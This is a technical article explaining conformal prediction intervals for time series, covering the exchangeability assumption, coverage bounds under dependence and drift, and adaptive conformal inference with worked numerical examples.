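# Conformal prediction for time series: adaptive conformal inference, EnbPI and their refinements

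## Conformal prediction and the exchangeability assumption

Conformal prediction is a statistical method that puts a prediction interval, a range of plausible outcomes, around the forecast of any predictive model. If a weather model forecasts a maximum of 21 degrees for tomorrow, conformal prediction might give an interval of 18 to 24 degrees. It sets the width so that the interval covers, or contains, the true value with a probability the user chooses beforehand, often 90%.

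Older methods build prediction intervals by assuming a distribution for the forecast errors, usually a Gaussian. Many economic and financial series have heavier tails than a Gaussian, as Stocker, Małgorzewicz and colleagues point out in *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Time Series Forecasting* (2025), and Gaussian intervals then understate the risk. Conformal prediction doesn't assume a particular distribution, and it works with any model, from a linear regression to a neural network. A bad model makes the intervals wider but doesn't reduce their coverage. In *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024), Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates trace the idea to Gammerman, Vovk and Vapnik in 1998, and the split version, which most people now use, to Papadopoulos and colleagues in 2002.

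Conformal prediction assumes only that the data are exchangeable, meaning that their joint distribution stays the same when their order is shuffled. Data from patients in a drug trial may come close to being exchangeable, but hourly electricity demand, share prices and temperatures do not.

### Split conformal prediction

Each observation pairs an input X, available at the time of the forecast, with an outcome Y. The user picks a target error rate α, the share of outcomes that may fall outside the interval. The procedure has four steps.

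1. Divide the past data into a training set and a calibration set, and fit the model f on the training set only.
2. Compute a nonconformity score for every pair in the calibration set. This is a number saying how badly the outcome fits the forecast. The usual choice is the absolute error, S = |Y − f(X)|.
3. Sort the n calibration scores from smallest to largest and take the one in position (1 − α)(n + 1), rounded up. This score is the threshold q.
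4. For a new input, collect all values of y whose score would be at most q. With the absolute error this gives the interval from f(X) − q to f(X) + q.

The calibration set must be separate from the training data. A model usually overfits the data it was trained on, so its errors there are smaller than on new data, and a threshold computed from them would be too low. Full conformal prediction needs no split, but it refits the model for every candidate value of y, which is rarely practical.

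With 99 calibration scores and α = 0.1, the threshold is the 90th smallest score, because 0.9 × (99 + 1) = 90. If a model forecasts electricity demand and its 90th smallest calibration error is 42 megawatts, the interval for a forecast of 1,000 megawatts runs from 958 to 1,042. The interval would be the same whether the nine larger errors were 50 or 5,000 megawatts.

The "+ 1" in step 3 matters in small samples. At α = 0.1 with 100 scores, the rule gives position 90.9, which rounds up to the 91st score; the 90th would give coverage of only 90/101, or 89.1%. With eight scores, the rule gives the ninth, which does not exist, so the threshold is infinite and the interval is the whole real line. A finite interval at this α requires at least nine calibration scores.

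### The rank argument

To see why setting q to the 90th smallest of 99 calibration scores gives 90% coverage, rank the new observation's score together with them from smallest to largest, and assume for now that no two of the 100 scores are equal. If the new score is at most q, at most 89 calibration scores lie below it, so its rank is at most 90. If it is larger than q, at least 90 calibration scores lie below it, so its rank is at least 91. The interval therefore covers the outcome exactly when the new score is among the 90 smallest of the 100. This follows from counting alone and holds for any 100 distinct numbers.

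If the hundred scores are exchangeable, every ordering of them is equally likely, so the new score is equally likely to have any of the hundred ranks. The probability that its rank is 90 or lower is therefore 90/100. Ties can only raise this probability, which is why the general statement uses "at least". With n calibration scores and no ties, the coverage is the position from step 3 divided by n + 1, which lies between 1 − α and 1 − α + 1/(n + 1).

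The argument does not depend on how accurate the model is or how its errors are distributed. Training the model on a separate set also makes every score the same fixed function of its own pair, so exchangeable pairs give exchangeable scores.

Independent draws from one distribution are exchangeable, but exchangeability does not require independence. Cards dealt from a shuffled deck are exchangeable even though each card dealt changes the odds for the next. Exchangeability requires that the joint distribution of the observations stay the same when they are reordered. All observations must therefore have the same distribution, and neighbours may not depend on each other more strongly than observations far apart.

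The 90% is an average over calibration sets as well as new observations, so the coverage from a particular calibration set may be higher or lower. *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (Angelopoulos and Bates, 2021) gives the exact distribution of this coverage for independent data. With 99 scores and α = 0.1, the coverage from one calibration set over infinitely many new observations follows a Beta(90, 10) distribution. Its mean is 0.9 and its standard deviation is about 0.03, so coverage of 87% or 93% would not be unusual. With 1,000 scores, coverage typically lies between 88% and 92%, and Angelopoulos and Bates recommend using roughly that many scores.

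### Quantile regression and intervals of varying width

When the score is the absolute error, every interval has the same width, 2q. If some outcomes are much harder to forecast than others, the intervals for the easier ones are wider than necessary. One remedy is to divide each error by σ(X), an estimate of the typical error at that input, which gives the interval f(X) ± qσ(X). Another starts from quantile regression, which Koenker and Bassett introduced in 1978.

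The τ-quantile of Y at a given input is the value that Y stays below with probability τ. Ordinary regression minimises squared errors and so estimates the mean of Y. Quantile regression estimates a quantile instead, by minimising the pinball loss. For an outcome y and a forecast v the loss is

- τ(y − v) if y is above v,
- (1 − τ)(v − y) otherwise.

For τ = 0.95, the loss is 1.9 when the outcome is two units above the forecast and 0.1 when it is two units below. This asymmetry pushes the loss-minimising forecast up until few outcomes remain above it. A small increase in the forecast v reduces the loss at rate τ for every outcome above v and increases it at rate 1 − τ for every outcome below. The two effects cancel when τ·P(Y > v) = (1 − τ)·P(Y < v), and for a continuous outcome this happens exactly when P(Y < v) = τ. At τ = 0.5, the loss is half the absolute error and the minimiser is the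 median.

The interval between the fitted 5% and 95% quantiles should cover 90% of outcomes and widen where the data are noisy, but the fitted quantiles are only estimates. Romano, Patterson and Candès (2019) note in *Conformalized Quantile Regression* that the known guarantees hold only for particular models, under regularity conditions, and asymptotically (as the sample size grows without limit), so they don't ensure coverage for a given finite sample. In their experiments, the uncorrected intervals from neural networks sometimes had coverage well below the target. The rank argument gives a finite-sample guarantee, which already holds with 99 calibration scores.

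Conformalized quantile regression (CQR), the method they propose, keeps the shape of the fitted interval and corrects its width by conformal prediction. Write lo(X) and hi(X) for the two fitted quantiles. The score is

S = max{lo(X) − Y, Y − hi(X)},

the distance from the outcome to the nearer end of the fitted interval, with a minus sign if the outcome lies inside. For a fitted interval from 40 to 60, an outcome of 63 scores 3, an outcome of 58 scores −2 and an outcome of 50 scores −10. The threshold q comes from the same sorting as before, and the final interval runs from lo(X) − q to hi(X) + q. A positive q widens an interval that was too narrow. A negative q shrinks one that was too generous.

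Romano and colleagues compared the scores on simulated data whose noise varied with the input. All three methods covered between 91% and 92% of outcomes, against a target of 90%. The average interval length was 2.91 with the plain absolute error, 2.86 with scaled errors and 1.99 with CQR. This was a single simulation with deliberately uneven noise, but CQR also gave shorter intervals than its competitors across eleven real datasets. *Calibrated Conformal Prediction Intervals for Microphysical Process Rates* (2026) uses CQR because the plain method's intervals have a fixed width.

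CQR still relies on the rank argument. A better score makes the interval more informative and may remove some of the differences between easy and hard periods, but it does not make the data exchangeable.

### How a time series breaks the assumption

In a time series, the outcome to be predicted always comes after the calibration points, even if those points are chosen at random from the past. It may well not be exchangeable with them, for three common reasons.

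Serial dependence means that observations close in time resemble each other. Barber and Pananjady (2025), in *Predictive inference for time series*, use a simple example, the moving average, where each error is a sum of recent random shocks. For example, each day's error might be that day's shock plus the previous day's. Errors on neighbouring days then have a correlation of one half because they share a shock, while errors two days apart are uncorrelated. Every error has the same distribution, but the sequence is not exchangeable, because shuffling it would separate correlated neighbours. If yesterday's error was one of the largest on record, today's is more likely than usual to exceed the threshold. Barber and Pananjady found coverage below the 90% target in such processes even when the forecast used the true regression function, although the shortfall was small for long calibration sets.

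The errors can also be dependent in size but not in direction. In daily share returns, for example, turbulent days tend to follow turbulent days. A threshold computed from a calm period is too small for a turbulent one, even if the model's predictions are too high as often as they are too low.

Drift is a gradual change in the process itself. Suppose a model forecasts the same level every day while the series climbs by one unit a day. The 99 calibration errors are 1, 2, 3 and so on up to 99, and the threshold is 90. The next error is 100, so the interval misses the new value. The rank argument requires all ranks to be equally likely, but this error is certain to rank 100th out of 100. Recalibrating every day on the latest 99 errors does not help, because the threshold is always ten units below the next error. Real series are noisier and a sensible forecaster would refit the model, but if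 errors are growing, a threshold based on past errors is still too low.

A change point is a sudden break in the process that generates the data. Stocker and colleagues imagine a website whose owner calibrates a model of daily visitors on data from January to November. On 1 December a viral video features the site, and traffic triples permanently. Suppose the site had 10,000 visitors a day and the threshold was 1,500. The model still forecasts about 10,000 visitors, but about 30,000 come, so the interval misses by a wide margin every day until somebody changes the model or the threshold. The threshold is too small because the calibration scores, though accurate, describe the model's errors before the video.

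### Four kinds of coverage

Once exchangeability fails, "90% coverage" can mean several things, and methods for time series differ in which of them they deliver.

Marginal coverage is the probability that a single interval contains its outcome, averaged over the randomness in the calibration set, the new input and the new outcome. The rank argument establishes this kind of coverage.

Conditional coverage is the probability that the interval contains the outcome given the current inputs, and it can differ greatly from marginal coverage. Angelopoulos and Bates give the example of a population with 90% of people in group A and 10% in group B. Intervals that always cover the outcome in group A and never in group B have 90% marginal coverage. For a time series, the inputs usually include the recent past, so 90% conditional coverage would mean 90% coverage in both calm and turbulent periods.

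No useful method can guarantee conditional coverage without assumptions on the distribution. *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference* (Barber, Candès and colleagues, 2019) restates the known result that, for inputs that vary continuously, a method with guaranteed conditional coverage must produce intervals of infinite expected length at almost every input. The paper also considers a weaker requirement, 90% coverage within every subgroup that makes up at least a tenth of the population. In general, no method meets it essentially better than raising marginal coverage from 90% to 99%, which makes the intervals much wider. Conditional coverage can be achieved asymptotically if the distribution changes smoothly with the input.

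Long-run coverage is the fraction of outcomes covered over a stretch of time, and it can be computed from a single observed series. A method that misses 25 times in 250 trading days has a long-run coverage of 90% over that period, whatever the chance of a miss was on any single day. Long-run coverage does not depend on when the misses occur. This hardly matters for exchangeable data, because every order of hits and misses is equally likely for a given number of misses, a fact that Marques (2023) uses in *Universal distribution of the empirical coverage in split conformal prediction*. In a time series, however, all 25 misses could fall in the same five weeks.

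Local coverage, the fraction covered within a short moving window, reveals such clusters. In *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*, Gibbs and Candès (2021) measured it over windows of 500 trading days for forecasts of share price volatility. They refitted a standard volatility model on the last 1,250 trading days, about five years, took the calibration scores from a window of the same length, and fixed the target error rate at 0.1. For four shares, the local coverage of this method strayed far from 90%. For instance, it failed to cover the volatility of the mortgage company Fannie Mae during the 2008 financial crisis. Gibbs and Candès chose these four from the twelve shares they examined because the failure was clear, so the results show that the method can fail but not how often. Even if misses were independent with a probability of 10%, coverage in a 500-day window would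 vary with a standard deviation of about 1.3 percentage points, but the deviations they plotted were much larger.

A moving calibration window was thus not enough in these cases. Stocker and colleagues sort the proposed repairs into four families. Weighted methods give more weight to the calibration scores most relevant to the new forecast, and block methods shuffle whole stretches of the series instead of single observations. Adaptive conformal inference (ACI), which Gibbs and Candès propose, widens the next interval after a miss and narrows it slightly after a hit. Ensemble batch prediction intervals (EnbPI) recalibrate on the recent errors of an ensemble of models fitted to resampled versions of the data.

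## How much coverage is lost when the data are not exchangeable

Almost no time series is exchangeable, but the coverage that conformal prediction loses as a result can be anything from a fraction of a percentage point to all of it. Whether a forecaster needs a special method depends on the size of this loss.

### Total variation and fixed weights

In *Conformal Prediction Beyond Exchangeability*, Barber, Candès and colleagues (2022) bound the coverage gap without any assumption on the data. The coverage gap is the amount by which coverage falls short of 1 − α. Their bound uses the total variation distance between two distributions, which is the largest difference between the probabilities they assign to the same event. This distance is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions that never produce the same values. A fair coin and a coin that lands heads 60% of the time are 0.1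 apart.

Number the calibration scores from 1 (the oldest) to n, and call the new score n + 1. Let d_i be the total variation distance between the joint distribution of all these scores and their distribution after score i and the new score trade places. For exchangeable data every d_i is zero. For ordinary conformal prediction the coverage gap is at most

(d_1 + d_2 + … + d_n) / (n + 1).

A forecaster who trusts recent data more can give recent scores more weight. Each calibration score gets a weight w_i between 0 and 1, fixed before anyone sees the data, and the new score gets weight 1. Dividing each weight by the total gives normalised weights v_i that add up to 1. The threshold is the smallest q for which the calibration scores up to q have at least 1 − α of the normalised weight. The new score is unknown, so its weight is placed at infinity. Barber and colleagues call this method nonexchangeable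 conformal prediction (NexCP). Its coverage gap is at most the sum of v_i·d_i over the calibration scores. With equal weights, it reduces to the ordinary method.

The proof adapts the rank argument. In any list of scores, those above the list's weighted (1 − α)-quantile carry at most α of the weight, so a position drawn at random, with probabilities equal to the weights, holds such a score with probability at most α. The proof then swaps the new score with the score in the drawn position. Whenever the interval misses, the score now in that position is above the swapped list's quantile. If the position is i, the swap changes the probability of this event by at most d_i, so the probability of a miss is at most α plus the weighted sum of the d_i. The argument works only if no calibration score has more weight than the new one, which is why the weights are capped at 1. Weights learned from the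 data need a different analysis.

If the observations are independent, d_i is at most twice the distance between the distribution of observation i and that of the new one. Geometric weights, w_i = ρ^(n+1−i), suit a distribution that drifts. With ρ = 0.99, the newest score has weight 0.99, a score 100 steps old has weight 0.37, and one 500 steps old has weight less than 0.01. Suppose there are 1,000 calibration scores and the distribution moves by at most 0.0001 in total variation per step. The bound on the coverage gap is then 0.0001 × 1,000, or 10 percentage points, for the ordinary method and 2 × 0.0001/(1 − ρ), or 2 points, with the geometric weights.

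If the distribution changed k steps ago, the geometric weights bound the coverage loss by ρ^k, however large the change. At ρ = 0.99, the bound is 37 percentage points after 100 steps and 5 after 300. A smaller ρ shrinks the bound faster but leaves fewer scores for estimating the threshold. At ρ = 0.9, the new score has more than a tenth of the total weight, so the calibration scores have less than 90% and a 90% interval is always the whole real line.

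Weights also don't help with the steadily climbing series whose errors were 1 to 99 and then 100. With ρ = 0.99 the threshold rises from 90 to 94, which is still too low. A weighted quantile is either one of the past scores or infinite, so no choice of weights gives a finite interval that covers an error larger than all previous ones.

Barber and colleagues compared the methods on simulated regression series of 2,000 observations each and on 3,444 observations of electricity transfers between two Australian states. They used full conformal prediction with least-squares regression, a target coverage of 90% and ρ = 0.99. In a third version, they also gave recent observations more weight when fitting the regression.

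| Data | Ordinary: coverage (width) | Weighted scores | Weighted scores and regression |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent, no change | 90.0% (3.31) | 90.7% (3.39) | 90.7% (3.42) |
| Two change points | 83.5% (5.99) | 88.4% (6.83) | 90.6% (4.13) |
| Gradual drift | 83.8% (3.73) | 88.8% (4.29) | 90.7% (3.45) |
| Electricity | 85.2% (0.565) | 89.0% (0.606) | 89.3% (0.527) |
| Electricity, shuffled | 89.9% (0.639) | 90.8% (0.652) | 90.8% (0.663) |

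Shuffling the electricity data restored the coverage of the ordinary method, so the order of the data caused the loss. The loss also varied over time, which the averages don't show. In the simulations, coverage dropped steeply after each change point, and on the electricity data it was low for a long stretch in the middle, when the transfers were noisier. Weighting the scores recovered most of the lost coverage but widened the intervals. Updating the regression as well made the intervals narrower than the original ones, because the forecasts improved.

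The bound explains why mild drift lowers coverage only slightly, but a forecaster cannot use it to certify the coverage on a particular series, because the distances d_i are unknown in practice.

### Dependence without drift

The swap bound is of little use for serial dependence. Today's error resembles yesterday's, and swapping it with one from last month separates the two. The swapped series is then easy to distinguish from the original, so d_i can be large for almost every i even if coverage is close to the target.

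Results for dependent data usually assume that the series is stationary, meaning that the joint distribution of a stretch of data does not depend on when the stretch begins. They also usually assume some form of mixing, meaning that the dependence between observations fades as the time between them grows.

*Exact and Robust Conformal Inference Methods for Predictive Machine Learning* (Chernozhukov, Wüthrich and Zhu, 2018) changes conformal prediction to preserve the dependence between observations. The method appends a candidate value for the outcome to the series, cuts the series into blocks and rotates it so that each block in turn comes last. The candidate enters the prediction set if more than a share α of these arrangements, including the original, have a score at least as large as the original's. Rotation keeps neighbouring observations together except where the two ends of the series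 meet.

For exchangeable data the coverage guarantee is exact. For other data it is approximate and has two conditions. The model's scores must be close to the scores that the true regression function would give, and those ideal scores, taken over all rotations, must have nearly the distribution of the ideal score for the new block. Strong mixing with coefficients that have a finite sum is enough for the second condition. If the scores are off by at most b and the distribution by at most a, coverage differs from 1 − α by at most

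6a + 4b + 2D(b + 2√b),

plus the probability that either condition fails. D is an upper limit on the density of the ideal score. For a single outcome with standard Gaussian errors, D is about 0.8. Even with a = 0 and b = 0.01, the bound is then more than 35 percentage points, so it is informative only for very accurate models.

Coverage was much better in their simulations, where the errors followed an AR(1) process, in which each error is a fixed coefficient times the previous one plus fresh noise. With series of 100 or 200 observations, coverage stayed very close to 90% over a wide range of coefficients and fell short only for very high ones. These simulations used blocks of a single observation and a regression that ignores the order of the data, which makes the method the same as ordinary full conformal prediction. The result is therefore also evidence for the unmodified method.

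Oliveira, Orenstein and colleagues (2022), in *Split Conformal Prediction for Dependent Data*, analysed split conformal prediction without requiring an accurate model. They assumed a stationary series with β-mixing, a stronger condition than strong mixing. The coefficient β(g) is the total variation distance between the actual joint distribution of the past and the future, separated by a gap of g steps, and the joint distribution they would have if they were independent. It falls exponentially with g for the standard autoregressive moving-average models and for GARCH models, which describe clustered volatility.

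Their proof cuts the calibration set into blocks. Blocks with a long enough gap between them behave almost like independent ones, so the share of calibration scores below a given threshold is close to the true probability. Coverage is then at least 1 − α − ε − δ − β(g), where

- ε is the allowed error in that share,
- δ is the probability of a larger error,
- g is the distance between the training data and the outcome.

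If the dependence fades fast enough, ε shrinks at the rate 1/√n, as it would for independent data. Oliveira and colleagues give a similar bound for the long-run coverage over a test period.

The bound is loose. For 1,000 independent scores and δ = 0.01, a bound of this kind allows a coverage loss of up to about 6 percentage points, but by the rank argument there is no loss. In *Drift-Aware Spectral Conformal Prediction for Non-Exchangeable Streaming Data*, Opoku and Banahene (2026) derived a bound of the same form and found it correct but vacuous at their calibration sizes.

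### Why weak dependence costs little

Barber and Pananjady obtained a much sharper result by returning to ranks. They remove a gap of g consecutive scores from the series, leaving an earlier and a later piece. In a stationary series whose dependence fades, the two pieces are nearly independent, so swapping them hardly changes the joint distribution. The swap puts a calibration score in the last position, where the new score was. Moving the gap along the series puts each score there in turn, and the rank argument applies again on average. Removing g scores shifts a rank by at most g places out of n + 1.

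They call the total variation distance between the two orders the switch coefficient, and it is at most 2β(g). For a model trained on separate data and a forecast that uses only the current input, the loss of coverage is at most

g/(n + 1) + 2β(g),

for whichever g makes this smallest. For independent data g = 0 gives no loss at all, as it should. In the moving-average example, where each error is the sum of today's and yesterday's shocks, a gap of one step makes the pieces independent. The loss with 99 calibration scores is then at most 1/100, so coverage is at least 89%. If each error also contained the nine shocks before those, the loss with 1,000 scores would still be at most 1 percentage point. The bound of Oliveira and colleagues has √(g/n) in place of g/n, which gives 10 points in the same case, before logarithmic factors.

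Dependence has little effect on coverage because every calibration score still has the same distribution as the new score, and only a few are close enough in time to resemble it. Dependence makes the threshold noisier, but the times it is too high nearly offset the times it is too low, so average coverage stays close to the target.

A model that uses the last L observations adds roughly L/n to the coverage loss, because consecutive scores then share inputs even if the data are independent. Training the model on the data just before the calibration set adds another small term, since the first calibration scores depend on the training data. Barber and Pananjady constructed stationary series whose loss is at least (1 − α)/4 times the bound, so nobody can tighten the bound by more than a constant factor without further assumptions.

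The bound on lost coverage varies greatly with how quickly the dependence fades. For a Gaussian AR(1) series with 500 calibration scores, it is less than 2 percentage points when the coefficient is 0.5 and more than 40 when the coefficient is 0.99.

### When errors persist

*Adaptive Conformal Predictions for Time Series* (Zaffran, Dieuleveut and colleagues, 2022) gives an example with 1,000 forecast errors simulated from an AR(1) process with coefficient 0.99. The first 500 errors served as the initial calibration set for 90% intervals on the rest. Although the calibration window moved forward at every step, the intervals covered only 72.6% of the outcomes, and many of the misses were consecutive. ACI covered 90% or 92% of the same outcomes, depending on its step size.

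This process is stationary and mixing, so coverage would approach 90% with a long enough calibration set. But the correlation between errors takes 69 steps to fall by half, so 500 errors estimate a mean only about as precisely as two or three independent ones would. A window of 500 errors can fall entirely within a period of small errors and give a threshold far too low for the period that follows.

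The 72.6% coverage comes from one simulated path, and the 500 test errors contain as little independent information as the calibration errors. Another path could easily have given coverage above 90%, so the figure shows that a large loss can occur but does not estimate the average loss.

Errors this persistent also suggest a poor forecast. Adding 0.99 times the latest error to the next forecast would leave only the fresh noise, which is independent from step to step. Ordinary conformal prediction would then be valid, and its intervals would be about seven times narrower.

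### Slowly changing series

Real series often combine dependence with drift. Halkiewicz (2026), in *Rolling-Origin Conformal Prediction under Local Stationarity and Weak Dependence*, studied a common practice for this situation, which is to take the threshold from the m most recent out-of-sample forecast errors. The analysis assumes that

- the error distribution changes smoothly, by at most L·k/T over k steps in a series of length T,
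- the errors are strongly mixing,
- their density near the threshold is neither zero nor unbounded,
- the fitted model's errors are close to those of an ideal forecast.

The resulting bound on the coverage error has four terms. Noise in the estimated threshold contributes a term of order 1/√m, and approximating the quantile by a linear formula adds a smaller remainder. Drift within the window contributes L·m/T, and the model's estimation error contributes a term that does not depend on m. A longer window reduces the noise but includes older errors. The sum of the noise and drift terms is smallest when m is proportional to T^(2/3), and the coverage error is then of order T^(−1/3). Leaving out the constants, the best window is 100 observations for a series of 1,000 and 400 for a series of 8,000, and the error for the longer series is half as large.

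These rates assume that the total drift stays the same as the series gets longer, so the drift per step shrinks. If the drift per step is fixed instead, the best window does not grow with T, and a longer history brings no improvement. The noise term overstates the loss of marginal coverage, since the effects of thresholds that are too high and too low partly cancel.

Halkiewicz tested the method on six real series and 93 series from the M4 forecasting competition. Using the recent window gave a better Winkler score than using the full history in 86% of comparisons, with a median improvement of 12.3%. This score adds a penalty for misses to the interval's width. Coverage stayed within 2 percentage points of the 90% target at short and medium horizons. The best window length grew in proportion to the series length raised to the power 0.61. The 95% confidence interval for this exponent, 0.42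 to 0.81, includes 1/2 as well as the predicted 2/3, so the data support a window that grows more slowly than the series but do not establish the exact rate.

### Which violations do serious harm

Short-lived dependence usually does little harm to marginal coverage. If a series is stationary and the calibration set is much longer than the time over which forecast errors stay dependent, a forecaster can use split conformal prediction unchanged. This includes many series with volatility clusters, although the prediction intervals will still miss more often in volatile periods.

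Dependence seriously reduces coverage when it lasts for a large part of the calibration period. Persistent errors then look much like a change in the distribution, and the theory for stationary series gives only a weak coverage guarantee.

Stocker and colleagues call distribution shift "the true problem", and the evidence supports them when the shift makes errors larger. If errors shrink, the intervals cover too much and are wider than necessary. Slow growth in the errors lowers coverage by a few percentage points, and a recent window or fixed weights can recover most of that loss.

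A change point can reduce coverage to zero for a time. Suppose the owner of the website whose traffic tripled on 1 December has 334 daily calibration scores, and every error after the video is larger than every error before it. With a moving window of 334 scores, the intervals miss on 33 consecutive days before the threshold reaches the smallest new error. Geometric weights with ρ = 0.99 shorten this run of misses to ten days.

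## Adaptive conformal inference: correcting the level after each outcome

After each outcome, adaptive conformal inference (ACI) adjusts which quantile of the past scores sets the threshold. After a miss, it uses a higher quantile for the next interval, and after a hit, a slightly lower one. Moving windows and fixed weights change only how much each past score counts. With those methods, a forecaster at α = 0.1 still takes the 90% quantile, even after a month in which every interval missed.

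Gibbs and Candès motivate ACI by noting that, after a distribution shift, intervals built for a 10% error rate may miss 20% of the time, but intervals built for some other rate, perhaps 3%, may miss 10% of the time. Such a rate exists if the calibration scores still span most of the range of the new errors. Nobody knows the rate in advance, and it changes as the series changes, so ACI looks for it by trial and error.

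### The update rule

ACI tracks one number, the working level α_t, which usually starts at the target, α_1 = α. Each time step has three parts.

1. Take the (1 − α_t)-quantile of the calibration scores as the threshold q_t, and issue the interval of all values whose score is at most q_t.
2. Observe the outcome. Set err_t = 1 if the interval missed it and err_t = 0 if the interval covered it.
3. Update the level: α_{t+1} = α_t + γ(α − err_t).

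The step size γ sets how far the level moves. Gibbs and Candès use γ = 0.005 in their experiments. With this step size and α = 0.1, a miss lowers the level by 0.005 × (1 − 0.1) = 0.0045, and a hit raises it by 0.005 × 0.1 = 0.0005. Nine hits offset one miss, so the level stays the same on average when one outcome in ten is a miss.

The table shows a short invented run with 1,250 calibration scores. The third column gives the threshold's rank among the scores, counting from the smallest. Gibbs and Candès use the plain quantile, without the "+ 1" of split conformal prediction, but omitting it makes little difference with so many scores.

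| Step | Level α_t | Position of threshold | Outcome | Change in level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1000 | 1,125 | hit | +0.0005 |
| 2 | 0.1005 | 1,125 | miss | −0.0045 |
| 3 | 0.0960 | 1,130 | miss | −0.0045 |
| 4 | 0.0915 | 1,136 | hit | +0.0005 |
| 5 | 0.0920 | 1,135 | | |

A miss moves the threshold up by five or six positions among the sorted scores, and a hit moves it down by less than one on average. The effect on the interval's width depends on how far apart the scores are. They usually lie close together around the 90% quantile, so the first few misses widen the interval only a little. The largest scores are usually further apart, so each miss widens the interval more once the threshold is among them.

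Twenty-two consecutive misses from the start lower the level to 0.001 and raise the threshold to the second-largest score. The 23rd miss lowers the level to −0.0035, which corresponds to a quantile above 100%. ACI takes this quantile to be infinite, so the next interval is the whole real line. An infinite interval cannot miss, so the level rises by 0.0005 at every step and is back at zero after seven infinite intervals.

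For the website whose traffic tripled on 1 December, ACI shortens the run of misses from 33 days to 13. This comparison uses the same moving window of 334 scores and the same rule for the threshold, with ACI starting from a level of 0.1 on that day. The run is shorter because each miss now raises the quantile as well as adding a large error to the window.

The forecasting model and the calibration scores may both change at every step. Gibbs and Candès recommend refitting the model on recent data, because ACI corrects the coverage of a poor forecast but can't make its intervals narrow. They also tried replacing err_t in the update with a weighted average of all errors so far, in which each error gets 0.95 times the weight of the one after it. The level moved more smoothly but otherwise followed almost the same path, so they kept the simpler rule. That rule is also a gradient-descent step on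 the pinball loss.

With few calibration scores, a small change in the level can move the threshold a long way. Susmann, Chambaz and Josse (2023), in *AdaptiveConformal*, an R package for these methods, therefore suggest a warm-up period to collect scores before the first interval. The starting level matters less over time.

### The long-run bound and its proof

The guarantee concerns the fraction of misses in the first T steps. For every T,

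|(err_1 + … + err_T)/T − α| ≤ (max{α_1, 1 − α_1} + γ)/(γT).

The proof requires that the level start between 0 and 1, and that the interval be defined as the whole line when the level is below 0 and as empty when the level is above 1.

The first step is to show that the level always stays between −γ and 1 + γ. Each update changes the level by less than γ, so a level of zero or more cannot drop below −γ in a single update. When the level is negative, the interval is the whole line and always contains the outcome, so the next level is higher. Similarly, when the level is above 1, the interval is empty and never contains the outcome, so the next level is lower.

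Step two adds up the updates. Each one adds γ(α − err_t) to the level, so after T steps

α_{T+1} = α_1 + γ[(α − err_1) + … + (α − err_T)].

The levels in between have cancelled, which is why mathematicians call such a sum telescoping. Rearranging gives

(err_1 + … + err_T) − αT = (α_1 − α_{T+1})/γ.

The left side is the number of misses minus the number the target allows. By step one, α_{T+1} lies between −γ and 1 + γ, so its distance from α_1 is at most max{α_1, 1 − α_1} + γ. Dividing by γ and by T gives the bound.

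This argument does not use probability. *Counterfactual Online Conformal Prediction Under Adaptive Logging* (2026), which reuses the proof, describes it as pathwise, meaning that it holds for each individual sequence of outcomes without assuming exchangeability, stationarity or anything else about the distribution. The bound holds even if an opponent sees each interval before choosing the outcome.

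The proof does not use conformal prediction either. Hallberg Szabadváry and Löfström (2024), in *Beyond Conformal Predictors*, point out that it only requires the prediction set to be the whole line at the low end of the range of levels and empty at the high end. For levels between 0 and 1, the method could issue completely random sets and the bound would still hold. They still recommend nested sets, in which a lower level always gives a set at least as large, because otherwise a stated confidence level has no sensible meaning.

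### What the bound gives after a finite number of steps

With α_1 = α = 0.1 and γ = 0.005, the bound is 0.905/(0.005T), or 181/T. It equals 0.181 at T = 1,000 and 0.018 at T = 10,000, so after 10,000 steps the intervals must have covered between 88.2% and 91.8% of the outcomes. The bound holds at every finite T, although it is loose when T is small. *Conformal Methods for Quantifying Uncertainty in Spatiotemporal Data* (Sun, 2022) nevertheless lists ACI's coverage guarantee as asymptotic.

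At T = 1,000, coverage is at least 87.9%, well above the 71.9% that the bound guarantees. By the equation in step two, the number of misses above the target of 100 is (0.1 − α_{T+1})/0.005. Since α_{T+1} is never below −0.005, there are at most 21 excess misses, or 121 misses in total. The larger number, 181, limits how far the misses can fall below the target, because the level can rise much further from 0.1 than it can fall.

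These limits on the number of misses do not grow with T. Independent misses, each with a probability of exactly 10%, would not stay within them, because the standard deviation of their count is 0.3√T, which exceeds 21 after 4,900 steps. In the long run, ACI thus keeps the number of misses closer to the target than ideal intervals would. Gui, Barber and Ma (2026), in *The cost of enforcing long-run coverage*, prove that any method with limits this tight must keep departing from the ideal intervals, even on independent data.

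Gibbs and Candès argue that the bound can't be improved much without assumptions about the starting level. They consider a simplified case in which the right level α* never changes and each update equals its expected value. The level approaches α* at a steady rate, and the difference between the average miss rate and α is close to |α_1 − α*|/(γT) for large T. For example, if the right level is 0.02 and ACI starts from 0.1 with γ = 0.005, the intervals produce about 0.08/0.005 = 16 more misses than the target rate allows as the level falls. The general bound must cover the worst possible α*, so it replaces |α_1 − α*| with the larger of α_1 and 1 − α_1.

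A larger step size makes the bound tighter, but the bound alone is a poor guide to choosing the step size. Hallberg Szabadváry and Löfström solve it for γ and find that setting γ = max{α_1, 1 − α_1}/(δT − 1) keeps the miss rate within δ of the target after T steps. With a starting level of 0.1, a guarantee of 1 percentage point at T = 1,000 requires γ = 0.1. A single miss would then lower the level from 0.1 to 0.01, and a second would make the next interval infinite.

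The bound also does not determine the probability that any particular interval will miss. *Adaptive Conformal Inference through the Lens of Blackwell Approachability* (2025) describes the change from ordinary conformal prediction as replacing a probability that holds for each test point with an average over all of them. Gibbs and Candès have results for single steps, but they acknowledge in *Conformal Inference for Online Prediction with Arbitrary Distribution Shifts* (2022) that these require strong assumptions, including a forecasting model that is never refitted.

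### Infinite intervals and the cost of clipping

On the steadily climbing series, no past score is large enough to cover the next error, so ACI covers the outcome only when its interval is infinite. With γ = 0.005, it misses 23 times in a row, which pushes the level below zero, and then issues seven infinite intervals, which bring the level back to zero. At zero the threshold is the largest past score, so the interval misses again. The level falls to −0.0045, and nine infinite intervals return it to zero. This cycle of one miss and nine infinite intervals repeats as long as the series climbs.

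Over 1,000 days, 880 intervals are infinite and the other 120 all miss. Coverage is 88%, as the bound requires. A better forecasting model would capture the trend, and few real series are this extreme, but the example shows that infinite intervals alone can supply the guaranteed coverage when the finite ones fail.

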